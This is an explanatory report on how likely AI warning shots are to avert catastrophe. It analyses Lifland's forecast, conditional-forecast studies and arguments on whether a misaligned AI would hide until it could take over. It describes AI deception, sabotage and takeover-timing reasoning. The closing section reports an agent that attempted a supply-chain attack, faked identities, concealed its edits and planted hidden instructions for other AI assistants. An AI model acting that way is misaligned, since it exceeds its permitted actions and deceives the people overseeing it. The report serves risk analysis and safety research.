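# Could AI warning shots turn a default catastrophe into a good future?

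## What is being asked, and the estimate it started from

An AI warning shot is an event, short of an existential catastrophe, that gives people visible evidence of the danger from advanced AI. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers, such as extinction. Researchers and forecasters who take the danger seriously disagree about how much a warning shot would help. Some hope governments and AI companies would change course after seeing something go badly wrong. Others expect the event to come too late, or people to explain it away.

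The question is how likely one or more warning shots would be to lead to a good long-term future if AI development would end in catastrophe without them. Events such as the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, have made this question less hypothetical.

The question goes back to an October 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), argued from governments' response to COVID-19 that warning shots would probably do little. Soares was writing as a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a comment on the post, the forecaster Eli Lifland, under the username elifland, estimated the chance that warning shots would do enough. The account's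 list of posts includes *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* (Lifland, 2022), an article published under Lifland's name a month earlier about the views of a forecasting group called Samotsvety.

In a comment, Lifland asked for the chance that a set of one or more warning shots "counterfactually tips the scales between doom and a flourishing future", given that doom was the default. The answer was 0.66%. That number is hard to interpret until most of the terms in the question are defined.

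### The terms of the question

**Default doom** is the assumption that, without a warning shot, AI would lead to extinction or permanent human disempowerment. The forecast is conditional on this assumption, so a reader who thinks it improbable can still ask what a warning shot would achieve if it were true.

The condition leaves out one kind of harm. A frightening demonstration of a technology's power can make governments want more of it. jacob_cannell, another commenter on Soares's post, gave the example of nuclear weapons, which Western governments hurried to build once scientists had convinced them that the bomb was feasible. Such a reaction could do great damage in a world on course for something better, but Lifland's forecast covers only worlds already on course for doom, where it cannot make the final outcome much worse.

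A **flourishing future** is a long-term outcome in which humanity survives, keeps its say over its future and does well. If a warning shot led to a worldwide crackdown that prevented extinction but left everyone under permanent tyranny, the result would not count as a flourishing future. To **tip the outcome** is to cause a flourishing future where doom would otherwise have happened.

**Misaligned AI** is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much of the worry about doom concerns a misaligned system too capable for people to stop.

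**Takeoff speed** is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff lasting several years would leave time for an incident, an inquiry and a new law, while one lasting several weeks might not leave time for any of them.

The **point of no return** is the moment after which no human response can prevent catastrophe. It can come well before the catastrophe itself. If a misaligned system had copied itself to computers that nobody could find or switch off, people might go on living normally for months with no remedy left. A useful warning shot therefore has to come before the point of no return. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* formally requires the event to come before the window for an effective preventive response closes. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* raises the related difficulty that by the time a model can do something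 dramatic enough to convince people, it may already have caused a catastrophe by another route.

Writers also differ over what counts as a warning shot. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment". That excludes an AI-assisted terrorist attack, since the AI might do exactly what its user wanted. The broader definition is any visible evidence of danger from advanced AI. It suits Lifland's forecast better, because Lifland thought an event could be useful without resembling the danger that most worries alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

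Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objects to the term "warning shot" on the grounds that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened that time, so one observer may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that an engineer can easily patch. The objection is a good reason to separate the event from the reaction to it. If an incident counted as a warning shot only when people heeded it, the definition would already answer much of this report's question. An incident that offers visible evidence therefore counts as a warning shot even if everybody ignores it.

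### Why "counterfactually", and why a set of events

An event makes a counterfactual difference when the outcome would have been different without it. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the everyday example of a writer, fond of pizza, who saw numbers that made the future feel real and changed habits almost at once. The numbers made the difference only if the writer would otherwise have carried on as before. If a doctor had been about to recommend the same change the following week, and the writer had been ready to make it, the change would have happened anyway.

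A warning shot fails this test if it doesn't change the outcome, even if a visible response follows. This can happen in two ways. A legislature might pass a strict AI law after an incident when it already had the votes to pass the same law. Or the incident might cause the law, but the law might be too weak to prevent catastrophe.

Lifland asked about a set of events because judging events one at a time would often miss their combined effect. Few incidents would persuade a large share of sceptics on their own, but a series of smaller ones might do so gradually. One incident could also lead officials to draft an emergency measure and another, a year later, could lead them to adopt it, in which case both would have contributed to the result.

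There is also a logical reason to compare the actual world with one that has no warning shots at all. Suppose two incidents occur, and either would have been enough to bring about the right response. Removing only one would make no difference, because the other would still bring about that response, but removing both would lead to doom. A forecaster who tested each incident separately would wrongly conclude that warning shots had achieved nothing.

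### Four kinds of warning shot

The broad definition covers events that have little in common apart from the alarm they cause.

One kind of warning shot is a failed act by a misaligned AI, where "failed" means that the act fell short of catastrophe. An AI system that tricked a chief executive into handing over the company's money would count, even if it got the money. Developers might also catch a model subverting security measures in a way that makes sense only if it is misaligned and trying to escape. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* treats this second example as an adequate warning because it would show both strong technical ability and clear misalignment, but it does not predict that anyone will catch a model doing it.

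*Human misuse.* Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) describes the possibility of a bad actor causing mass casualties with an AI-enabled bioweapon, a risk the largest AI companies have themselves highlighted. Such an attack would be evidence that people can use AI to do great harm, but it would not be evidence that AI systems have dangerous goals of their own. The obvious remedies, such as tighter control over who may use a model, would not stop a misaligned system.

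AI systems that manage money might accidentally set off a bank run and then a wider economic collapse that nobody wanted and no system was working towards. The harm could be very large, but the lesson could still be unclear because the public might blame the bank or its regulator.

*An alarming test result.* Researchers might place a model in a controlled setting and watch it deceive them or try to disable its own monitoring. Such a test hurts nobody and can come early, but sceptics can dismiss the result. Gwern expected that some models' bad behaviour would be hard to draw out in normal use, so anyone who produced it through elaborate prompting would be accused of inducing it.

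One incident can belong to more than one group, and people may argue over which. habryka, commenting on Soares's post, guessed that after a warning shot some people would blame an evil chief executive and see no general lesson about AI.

### The four steps and their numbers

Lifland's forecast, the **four-step estimate**, divides the path from a warning shot to a flourishing future into four steps and gives each a probability. Two of the steps depend on the "alignment community / EA" (the comment's term). EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much money and effort into AI safety.

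| Step | What has to happen | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| Plan | The alignment community or effective altruists have a plan for responding well | 50% |
| Influence | They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| Effect | The plan tips the outcome, given default doom | 5% |

**Occurrence.** Lifland gave two reasons for the 75%. First, Lifland leaned towards the fairly fast takeoff that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected, rather than the slower one associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but thought that even a fairly fast takeoff would bring some significant warning shots, with less time to react to them. Second, Lifland had recently come to think that advocates with a plan ready could use almost any event that frightened people about AI, whether or not it matched the alignment community's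 greatest fears.

This second reason makes a warning shot more likely, since accidents and misuse count in full, but it may also make the later steps harder. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger pointed to the wide conceptual gap between the AI systems likely to produce an early warning shot and a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Bensinger argued that if governments could not respond to a possible laboratory leak with a policy on laboratory leaks, they were even less likely to respond to an early warning shot with a policy on superintelligence. Lifland would presumably answer that governments need not make that connection themselves if they are frightened enough to adopt a plan written by people who already have, though a great deal would then depend on the plan.

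A **response plan** is a detailed set of actions that advocates could propose as soon as a warning shot occurs. The 50% is a compromise between a poor starting point and some hope of improvement. Lifland doubted that very good plans existed in 2022 and said that scenario planning is hard, but also that talented people were working on the problem and that Lifland intended to help them.

**Influence.** Lifland was "relatively optimistic" about this step because the community seemed to be gaining influence, and a shortage of plans was holding it back more than a shortage of influence. Lifland added in the same passage that the best plans might be quite drastic, which probably explains why influence still received the lower of the two numbers. A drastic plan, such as a worldwide halt to AI development, needs far more influence than a mild one, such as a request for more safety research.

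**Effect.** The 5% lowers the final figure more than any other number, and it has the least support. Lifland called it "a quick gut-level guess". The reasoning is that AI risk is very hard to reduce by any means, so even a good plan, properly carried out, would usually fail. The number is above zero because a warning shot might open a **policy window**, a short period in which an event makes a previously unlikely policy possible, and some of the policies adopted then might be drastic enough to work.

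Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0066, or about 0.66%. That means warning shots would save about one in every 150 worlds otherwise headed for doom.

Lifland remarked that this might sound low but seemed "pretty high in my book" for making a difference on AI risk. The remark fits with the 5%, since someone who believes that almost nothing moves the odds will value a single route worth two-thirds of a percentage point, particularly when humanity's whole future is at stake. Lifland also warned that the forecast was quick and the numbers "very rough". They were not based on survey or historical data, and the second decimal place comes from the multiplication.

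### A rival estimate from the same discussion

Thomas Larsen, another commenter, had asked Lifland to make a forecast before reading Larsen's own, so the two forecasts are independent. Larsen multiplied three probabilities: a below 10% chance that a warning shot happens, about an 80% chance that civilisation then moves resources into alignment and becomes more cautious about making AI more capable, and about a 70% chance that this shift is enough for someone to build and deploy an aligned artificial general intelligence (an AI with broadly human-level abilities) before the world is destroyed. The product is below 5.6%.

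The two forecasts differ much more than their totals suggest. Given a warning shot, Larsen's numbers imply a 56% chance of success, and Lifland's imply just under 1%. Part of the difference is that they answered different questions. Larsen estimated the chance that the extra effort would be enough, but didn't assume that humanity would have failed without it. Some of Larsen's successes would therefore occur in worlds that would have avoided catastrophe anyway, which Lifland's condition excludes.

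The rest of the difference is a real disagreement about who would respond. Larsen largely accepted Soares's pessimism about governments but thought that machine-learning researchers mattered more and would be easier to influence. Larsen expected OpenAI to shift most of its resources to alignment research after a warning shot. Two other commenters, evhub and Rohin Shah, also thought a warning shot would matter mainly through its effect on AI companies. habryka did not believe Larsen's figure of about 30 alignment staff at OpenAI and offered to bet against the predicted shift.

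If Larsen is right about the companies, Lifland's 0.66% is too low, because it counts only successes that come through a plan the alignment community or effective altruists have prepared and have the influence to push through. It leaves out cases where a company becomes alarmed and changes course on its own. Soares's argument does not rule out that route. Soares argued against expecting governments to start behaving sensibly after a warning shot, but allowed that someone could defend the view that government help was never necessary.

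## How the four probabilities combine

The four-step estimate is a chain of conditional probabilities. Each number after the first gives the chance of one step on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. With a vertical bar standing for "given", the chain is:

b = P(shot) × P(plan | shot) × P(influence | shot, plan) × P(effect | shot, plan, influence)

Every term also assumes default doom, and b is the chance that warning shots tip the outcome.

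The conditions can change the numbers a great deal. The relevant probability is that governments would adopt a drastic plan from AI safety advocates when something has just alarmed the public and a response plan is ready. That could be far higher than the probability in an ordinary year, which a forecaster who ignored the conditions might put near zero. Lifland attached this condition explicitly only to the last step, but the multiplication is valid only if the plan and influence steps are conditional too.

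On the other hand, assuming default doom may make warning shots less likely. Doomed worlds are more likely to contain AI systems that hide what they are doing until nobody can stop them. Will Aldred, commenting online on a forecasting study, wrote that the most dangerous AIs would probably be good at avoiding warning shots. If so, 75% may be fair for the world in general but too high for the worlds Lifland's question is about.

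### Which number matters most

A warning shot occurs and a plan is ready in 0.75 × 0.50 = 37.5% of doomed worlds. Advocates get the plan carried out in 35% of those, or about 13% of doomed worlds. The plan then changes the outcome in 5% of those, or 0.66% of doomed worlds.

Replacing some of the numbers with certainty shows how much each of them holds the total down:

| Assumption | Chance of tipping the outcome (b) |
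|---|---|
| Lifland's four numbers | 0.66% |
| A warning shot is certain | 0.875% |
| A good plan is certain | 1.3% |
| Enough influence is certain | 1.9% |
| Shot, plan and influence are all certain | 5% |
| The plan is certain to work if carried out | 13% |

Once a warning shot has occurred, the estimate rises by only about a fifth of a percentage point, so a reader who accepts Lifland's other numbers should not become much more hopeful after an alarming incident. Better planning and more influence could raise the estimate more, but even perfect success at both would leave the total at 5%, because it cannot exceed the probability of the last step.

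Doubling any one of the four probabilities doubles their product, so in that sense they matter equally. But some can rise further than others. The chance of a warning shot can grow by only a third before it reaches 100%, while the chance that the plan works could in principle grow twentyfold.

Errors in the individual probabilities also multiply. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by asking whether four layers of protection would all fail, judging each on the assumption that the previous ones have failed. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of holding gets about a 66% chance of destruction, while an optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance gets 0.01%. A ninefold difference in each layer's chance of failing thus becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction.

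Lifland's chain is just as sensitive. Halving all four numbers gives 0.04%, and doubling them, with the first capped at 100%, gives 7%. Few people could defend their guesses on these questions to within a factor of two, so the chance could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

### From doomed worlds to all worlds

Every figure so far applies only to worlds headed for doom. The gain across all worlds is b times D, the chance of doom by default.

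Forecasters disagree widely about D. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with opposing views and published the results in 2024. A group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. A sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events), put it at 0.12%. Warning shots would save about one world in 760 using the experts' figure, and about one in 127,000 using the sceptics'.

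Neither figure is exactly D, which is the chance of doom with no warning shots at all. Someone who forecasts catastrophe has already allowed for the good or harm warning shots might do. The difference is trivial if b is as small as Lifland thought, but if warning shots are powerful, D could be well above the ordinary forecast, because the forecaster would already expect them to prevent some catastrophes.

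### What the chain leaves out

A shocking event could make politicians more willing both to listen and to adopt a plan strong enough to work. Suppose half of all warning shots are major and half minor. After a major one, advocates have a 60% chance of getting their plan carried out, and the plan has a 9% chance of working. After a minor one, the chances are 10% and 1%. These average to Lifland's 35% and 5%, but calculating b separately for each case and then averaging gives about 1.0%, roughly 1.5 times 0.66%.

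The error is in the input, not the formula. Most of the plans carried out in this example follow major events, so the correct number for the last step is nearly 8%. A forecaster who enters 5% has averaged over all warning shots instead of only those in which the advocates succeeded.

The opposite mistake is also easy to make. A mild plan might have a 50% chance of adoption and a 1% chance of working if adopted, and a drastic plan a 5% chance of adoption and a 20% chance of working. Someone who judges influence by the mild plan and effect by the drastic one will multiply 50% by 20% and get 10%, but the overall chance of success is 0.5% for the mild plan and 1% for the drastic one.

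Lifland asked about a set of events, but the later steps are worded as if advocates get only one attempt. If three warning shots occur, and each independently gives advocates a 17.5% chance (0.50 × 0.35) of having a plan and pushing it through, they have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because officials who failed to act the first time might have learned from it or grown used to the alarm.

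However, more attempts may not raise the ceiling. Advocates can choose better next time if a plan usually fails because they chose badly, but if it fails because the technical problem is too hard, a second attempt will probably fail for the same reason. In that case, three warning shots give at most 44% × 5%, or about 2.2%.

A second term can cover the route that the chain omits, in which governments or AI companies act without the alignment community:

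b = P(shot) × [p × i × e + (1 − p × i) × r]

Here p, i and e are the last three numbers in Lifland's chain, and r is the chance that governments and companies, acting on their own, turn a bad outcome into a good one when the community's plan is not carried out. With Lifland's numbers, an r of just 1% adds 0.62 percentage points, which nearly doubles the estimate to about 1.3%. An r of 10% would bring the total to almost 7%, mostly from actions the original forecast did not consider. Lifland's low figure therefore depends on an unstated assumption that r is close to zero.

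### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that estimates made this way tend to be too low. His main example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

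Yudkowsky blamed three errors. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. For example, a Trump who had won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in 2015. People also overlook other routes to the same result. Finally, they prefer moderate probabilities because 90% or 95% sounds overconfident, so adding enough stages can make almost anything look improbable.

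Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's breakdown of the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered that every number in it was already conditional on the earlier ones and that no other route to revival was likely enough to matter. But Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine being properly surprised by a run of successes, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

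Kaufman also pointed out that two failures are weak evidence of how well the method usually works. Businesses routinely use it to predict what share of people will complete a series of steps, and according to Kaufman, it works much better than guessing the overall rate. This evidence applies only partly to AI warning shots, because a business can measure how many customers complete each step and correct its figures, while there is no record of many civilisations responding to such warnings.

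*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that multiplying conditional probabilities systematically gives answers that are too low, though its author was only 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later made the same criticism of the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone.

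The blogger gave a 60% chance to one stage, in which people would catch a dangerous AI, shut it down and ban such systems. Harms replied that this required the AI to be frightening, people to notice, people to unite against it, people to win, and the ban to last more or less permanently. If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about one in three. The reply fairly applies the blogger's own method, but the same objection that Harms raised against the original estimate applies to this one.

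The dispute also shows that the fallacy can favor either side. Extra stages make a chain's final outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is doom, as in the blogger's chain, or rescue, as in Lifland's.

Lifland's estimate omits other routes, which is a plain case of Yudkowsky's second error. The first error is plausible too. If governments had just carried out the alignment community's plan, AI risk would have turned out to be more manageable than it looked in 2022, and the 5% may not reflect that. The preference for middling numbers explains less of the low estimate, because the fourth number, 5%, isn't middling. Raising the first three to 90% each would still give only 3.6%.

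Adding routes to correct for all this can produce the opposite error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. Someone who lists ten ways a warning shot might save the world and gives each a modest-sounding 5% will end up with about 40%, even if none of the ten is at all likely.

### Allowing for harm

A full account would also include worlds that were on course for a good future until a warning shot sent them towards doom, perhaps by setting off a race to build more powerful AI. If h is the chance of this in a world with a good default, the net gain across all worlds is:

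net gain = D × b − (1 − D) × h

With D at 20% and b at 0.66%, the first part is 0.13%. The second part cancels it when h reaches about 0.16%, or roughly one in 600. No one can estimate h that precisely, so even someone who fully accepts Lifland's figure can't conclude from it that warning shots are good on balance.

The result depends heavily on D. If D is 20%, a good outcome is four times as likely as a catastrophe by default, so b has to be more than four times h for warning shots to help overall. If D is 50%, b only has to exceed h. If D is 80%, warning shots would help overall unless h was above 2.6%. Two people could therefore agree about how governments would behave after an incident and still disagree about whether to welcome one, because one of them thinks catastrophe is more likely by default.

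The formula also treats every outcome as either doom or a flourishing future. It leaves out the people a warning shot might kill or injure, as well as futures in which humanity survives under permanent tyranny.

### Asking forecasters directly

Researchers can avoid the chain altogether by asking forecasters for the chance of doom if a certain event happens and the chance if it does not, then comparing the two. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, does something close to this.

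The team interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and asked which future events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and selected a few for closer study. Eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts estimated how likely the events were and how likely extinction would be if they happened. The experts were short of time, so each answered only a random selection of the questions, and at most six experts answered any one question.

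One event was an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" by 2030, in which AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. The Forecasting Research Institute set several thresholds, and meeting any one of them would count as the event. For example, AI systems in a country could freeze the assets of at least 1% of its population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months or longer.

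The table gives the average answers for this event and three others. The multiplier is the chance of extinction if the event happens, divided by the forecaster's starting estimate.

| Event | Superforecasters: likelihood, multiplier | Experts: likelihood, multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16%, 13× | 37%, 1.9× |
| A leading laboratory's AI proves deceptive after a costly incident, by 2030 | 32%, 3.2× | 66%, 1.1× |
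| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power, by 2050 | 38%, 2.4× | 54%, 1.4× |
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response does not reduce the risk, by 2050 | 6%, 23× | not asked |

Every multiplier is above one, so on average both groups thought extinction more likely if a warning shot occurred. For the experts, administrative disempowerment would raise the chance from about 17% to about 32%, based on five people's forecasts. The superforecasters started from an average of 0.25%. Their thirteenfold increase comes almost entirely from one person, who thought the event very unlikely but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Of the other seven, three would not have changed their estimates and one would have lowered theirs.

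The million-deaths question has the largest multiplier, but it assumes that the response fails, so it cannot show what forecasters expect from an event whose consequences are still undecided.

Even the other three questions do not measure what warning shots cause. The experts' answers surprised Aldred, who separated two effects of a warning shot. It is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises the estimated risk of doom. It may also prompt politicians, companies and the public to act, which would lower the actual risk. A conditional forecast combines both effects. McCaslin and colleagues note that they neither limited the trees to causal links nor asked the experts about causes.

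An invented example shows how misleading the mixture can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. In the dangerous world, the chance of a warning shot is 60%, and the chance of doom without one is 40%. In the safe world, these figures are 10% and 5%. In both worlds, a warning shot cuts the chance of doom by a quarter. A forecaster who knew all this would put doom at 26% if a warning shot happened and 16% if none did. The warning shot would look harmful even though it reduced the danger in both worlds, because seeing one is strong evidence that the world is the dangerous one.

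Replying to Aldred, the Forecasting Research Institute cautioned against reading much into so few answers and suggested that the experts might have thought administrative disempowerment unlikely to provoke a useful response, or particularly hard to recover from. It also reported a contrasting result from its exercise with concerned and sceptical groups, whom it had asked about "escalating warning shots" that killed large numbers of people or did great damage. The concerned group, which overlapped substantially with the experts in *Conditional Trees*, said that such events would lower their estimate of doom, mostly because of the galvanising effect Aldred had described. For the estimate to fall, that effect had to outweigh the evidence such events would give of how dangerous AI was.

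Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* similarly expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a catastrophe that killed 10% of the world's population.

To test Lifland's estimate, researchers would instead have to ask forecasters how much the chance of doom would change if warning shots were removed from a world just as dangerous as this one. Even then, a small panel could not confirm or refute an effect as small as 0.66%. If the chance of doom without warning shots were 17%, an effect of that size would lower it to about 16.9%, and the forecasters disagree with one another by far more than that.

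## Whether warning shots come in time

Lifland gave a 75% chance to the first step, that at least one warning shot happens. This estimate is easy to believe if any frightening event counts, but harder if the event has to come from a misaligned AI, which might have good reason to show no sign of danger until nobody could stop it.

### Why a dangerous AI might stay quiet

Suppose an AI system has long-term goals that conflict with what people want, and knows that its developers test it, read what it writes, and can retrain it or switch it off. If it defies them while it is weak, it will lose and they will remove those goals, whereas if it behaves well, they will give it more computing power and access. Almost any long-term goal would therefore give it a reason to cooperate until it is likely to win, so people would see no open defiance before the attempt that succeeded.

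Daniel Kokotajlo compared an AI takeover to a mutiny. A ship's captain seldom sees a small, failed mutiny before the real one, because sailors who mean to seize the ship keep quiet until enough of them have joined. Kokotajlo distinguished the abilities to take over, to deceive people, and to judge whether an attempt would work. Even if all three improved gradually, there would be no warning if AI systems became good at deception and judgement first, because none would try to take over until it could succeed.

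In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) wrote, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argued that any disaster people survive almost has to come from a much weaker system. They also doubted that the damage would grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no stage at which AI is both plainly alarming and still easy to stop.

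Observation can't easily refute this, because a well-hidden misaligned system behaves like a harmless one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced this problem when it tested whether three of Anthropic's Claude models would sabotage research. AISI found no sabotage but cautioned that a sophisticated model might act only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might not catch such a model.

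But the argument makes strong assumptions. The system must have lasting goals, judge its chances accurately, and have as much time as it needs. Any of these assumptions might be false for actual AI systems.

### Why some systems might act too early

A system that is excellent at programming can still be poor at predicting how governments, companies and armies would respond if it attacked. It would have had little chance to practise, because even a small trial could expose it. One reckless system is also enough to produce a warning. Even if the best model judged its chances well, an inferior imitation or a badly retrained older model might seriously misjudge its own.

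Time pressure could also lead an AI to attempt a takeover and fail. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that developers now retrain and replace models frequently, which makes the older picture of one system patiently pursuing a plan less plausible. A model that expected to lose its goals before it was strong enough to take over might make a clumsy or partial attempt.

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of winning if it acts now, and would have a 90% chance in a few years if its goals survived until then. If it thinks its goals have a 10% chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 9% chance of winning, so it should wait. If it thinks they have only a 1% chance, waiting gives it a 0.9% chance of winning, so it does better to act now, even though it will almost certainly fail.

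A third reason to expect early failures is the **winner's curse**. At an auction where nobody knows what an item is worth, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated its value, and so pays too much. Similarly, the first AI system to attempt a takeover may be the one that most overrates its chances.

Suppose 100 misaligned systems each need ten years to prepare, and each makes its own estimate of that time. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, so most fall between eight and twelve. The lowest of the 100 will typically be about five years, and the system that made it will attack far too soon. With ten systems the lowest estimate is typically about seven years, and with three it is a little over eight.

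The result depends on the systems making different mistakes. If a shared error accounts for 90% of the variance in their estimates, the lowest of the 100 estimates is typically about 8.4 years, about the same as with three independent systems. A hundred near-copies of one model would therefore be less likely to produce an early blunder than a hundred independent systems.

The winner's curse argument faces two further objections. First, experienced bidders know about the curse and lower their bids, and a capable AI could likewise allow for its own optimism. Second, developers block some attempts. The better they are at blocking weak systems, the more capable the first system to get past them will be, so good defences might prevent minor public incidents and the first one outsiders see might be severe. The blocked attempts would still be evidence, but only if the developer recognised what they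 meant and told others.

The hiding argument is no reason to expect fewer accidents or less human misuse, and both count towards Lifland's 75%.

### Carlsmith's window for useful warnings

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) expected early warnings but doubted that they would continue. Weak systems are easier to stop and worse at foreseeing when people will stop them, so if misalignment is a real problem, people should see some of them lie, break out of contained environments or take resources without permission. Carlsmith counted all of these as warning shots, including those that researchers provoke on purpose in a controlled setting.

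Other things being equal, Carlsmith wanted warning shots to happen early. An early failure is easier to contain, and researchers and governments have longer to understand it and work on the cause.

A warning shot can also come too early to show much. The most worrying behaviour is to act well during testing while planning to seek power afterwards. A system can do that only if it has some understanding of itself, people, and the difference between a test and real use. Carlsmith did not think GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, met this condition when it gave false information.

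That leaves a window between when AI systems can attempt this kind of deceit and when they do it well. Carlsmith allowed that the window might be very short or might not exist. The awareness that lets a system see the benefits of power may be much the same as the awareness that lets it avoid getting caught. If so, systems could become able to avoid getting caught soon after they can see the benefits of power, even if AI in general were improving slowly.

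The same reasoning implies that warning shots may become rarer without any improvement in safety. A more capable system is better at working out what people want to see and which misdeeds they would detect. Training can make this worse, because penalising a model for lying may teach it either to stop lying or only to avoid lies that developers can detect. Developers would see fewer lies in either case, and might conclude that they had fixed the problem or that earlier models had misbehaved only because they were not very intelligent.

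A count of known incidents is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many harmful attempts AI systems make and what share of them people notice. Suppose AI systems make 100 harmful attempts in one year and people notice half of them. If people notice only five the next year, the systems may have made ten attempts and people again noticed half, or the systems may have made another 100 and people noticed only one in twenty.

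### Would similar systems fail together?

In a 2020 essay on how similar advanced AI systems would be to one another, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave another reason to expect no warning. He was concerned about **deceptive alignment**, in which a model behaves well in training as a strategy for pursuing other goals later. If the first advanced system were deceptive and its developers didn't notice, Hubinger expected most later systems to be deceptive too. These systems could then coordinate, wait, and act against people at the same time, leaving no chance of recovery.

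Hubinger had several reasons to think the systems would share the same wrong goals. Many would be exact copies of one another. Developers would use one generation to help build the next, so a misaligned model could influence its successors. Developers would also adapt existing models to new tasks with a little extra training, which Hubinger thought would usually leave their underlying goals unchanged. Even models trained from scratch might go wrong in similar ways if companies used the same methods.

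Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that systems would use similar algorithms but expected companies to train them on different data for different jobs, and did not see why their mistaken goals would match. Shah also listed five ways in which people might still get a warning:

- A system is too incompetent for anyone to call it aligned or misaligned, but it does something bad enough to show what a more capable version would do.
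- A misaligned system tries to deceive people and does it badly.
- A competent misaligned system faces replacement and takes a long shot.
- A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned.
- Another AI system demonstrates it.

Shah conceded that similarity would make the last of these less likely, since a deceptive system would not expose its allies. Hubinger thought it would also make the second and third less likely, because a coordinated attack is harder to bungle and a system loses less by being replaced if its successor has the same goals. By the arithmetic above, its goals would then be very likely to survive, so it should wait.

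Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning shot. Shah included anything that could persuade experts, even a problem that developers caught during training. Hubinger counted only obvious harm caused by a model in real use. Kokotajlo had first imagined that someone would have to die or lose millions of dollars. Shah agreed that there might be no failed takeover attempt before the first successful one, but thought this mattered little because AI systems would also deceive people about smaller things.

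Shah then put numbers on events of different severity:

| Warning from a misaligned AI | Shah's probability |
|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly embarrassment or lost trust | 95% |
| Conduct comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement | 90% |
| Great damage and worldwide news | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

These figures assume that AI improves without a sudden jump and that nobody has solved the alignment problem by the time highly capable systems do much of the world's work. Shah noted that the figures would be lower for worlds that end in catastrophe, because catastrophe is more likely without a warning. Lifland's condition is broader, since it covers every world that would be doomed without a warning, including those that a warning saves. Shah's 60% and 20% still look high for Lifland's question, given Aldred's point about hiding.

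### The attack on a real software project

In a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise, AISI had AI agents look for a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

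In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people use. It proposed a malicious change to a public software project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also tried to plant hidden instructions that would get other people's AI coding assistants to run its code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

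The one-in-five rate doesn't show how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use, because the test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, a mistake also led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in other runs where one was available.

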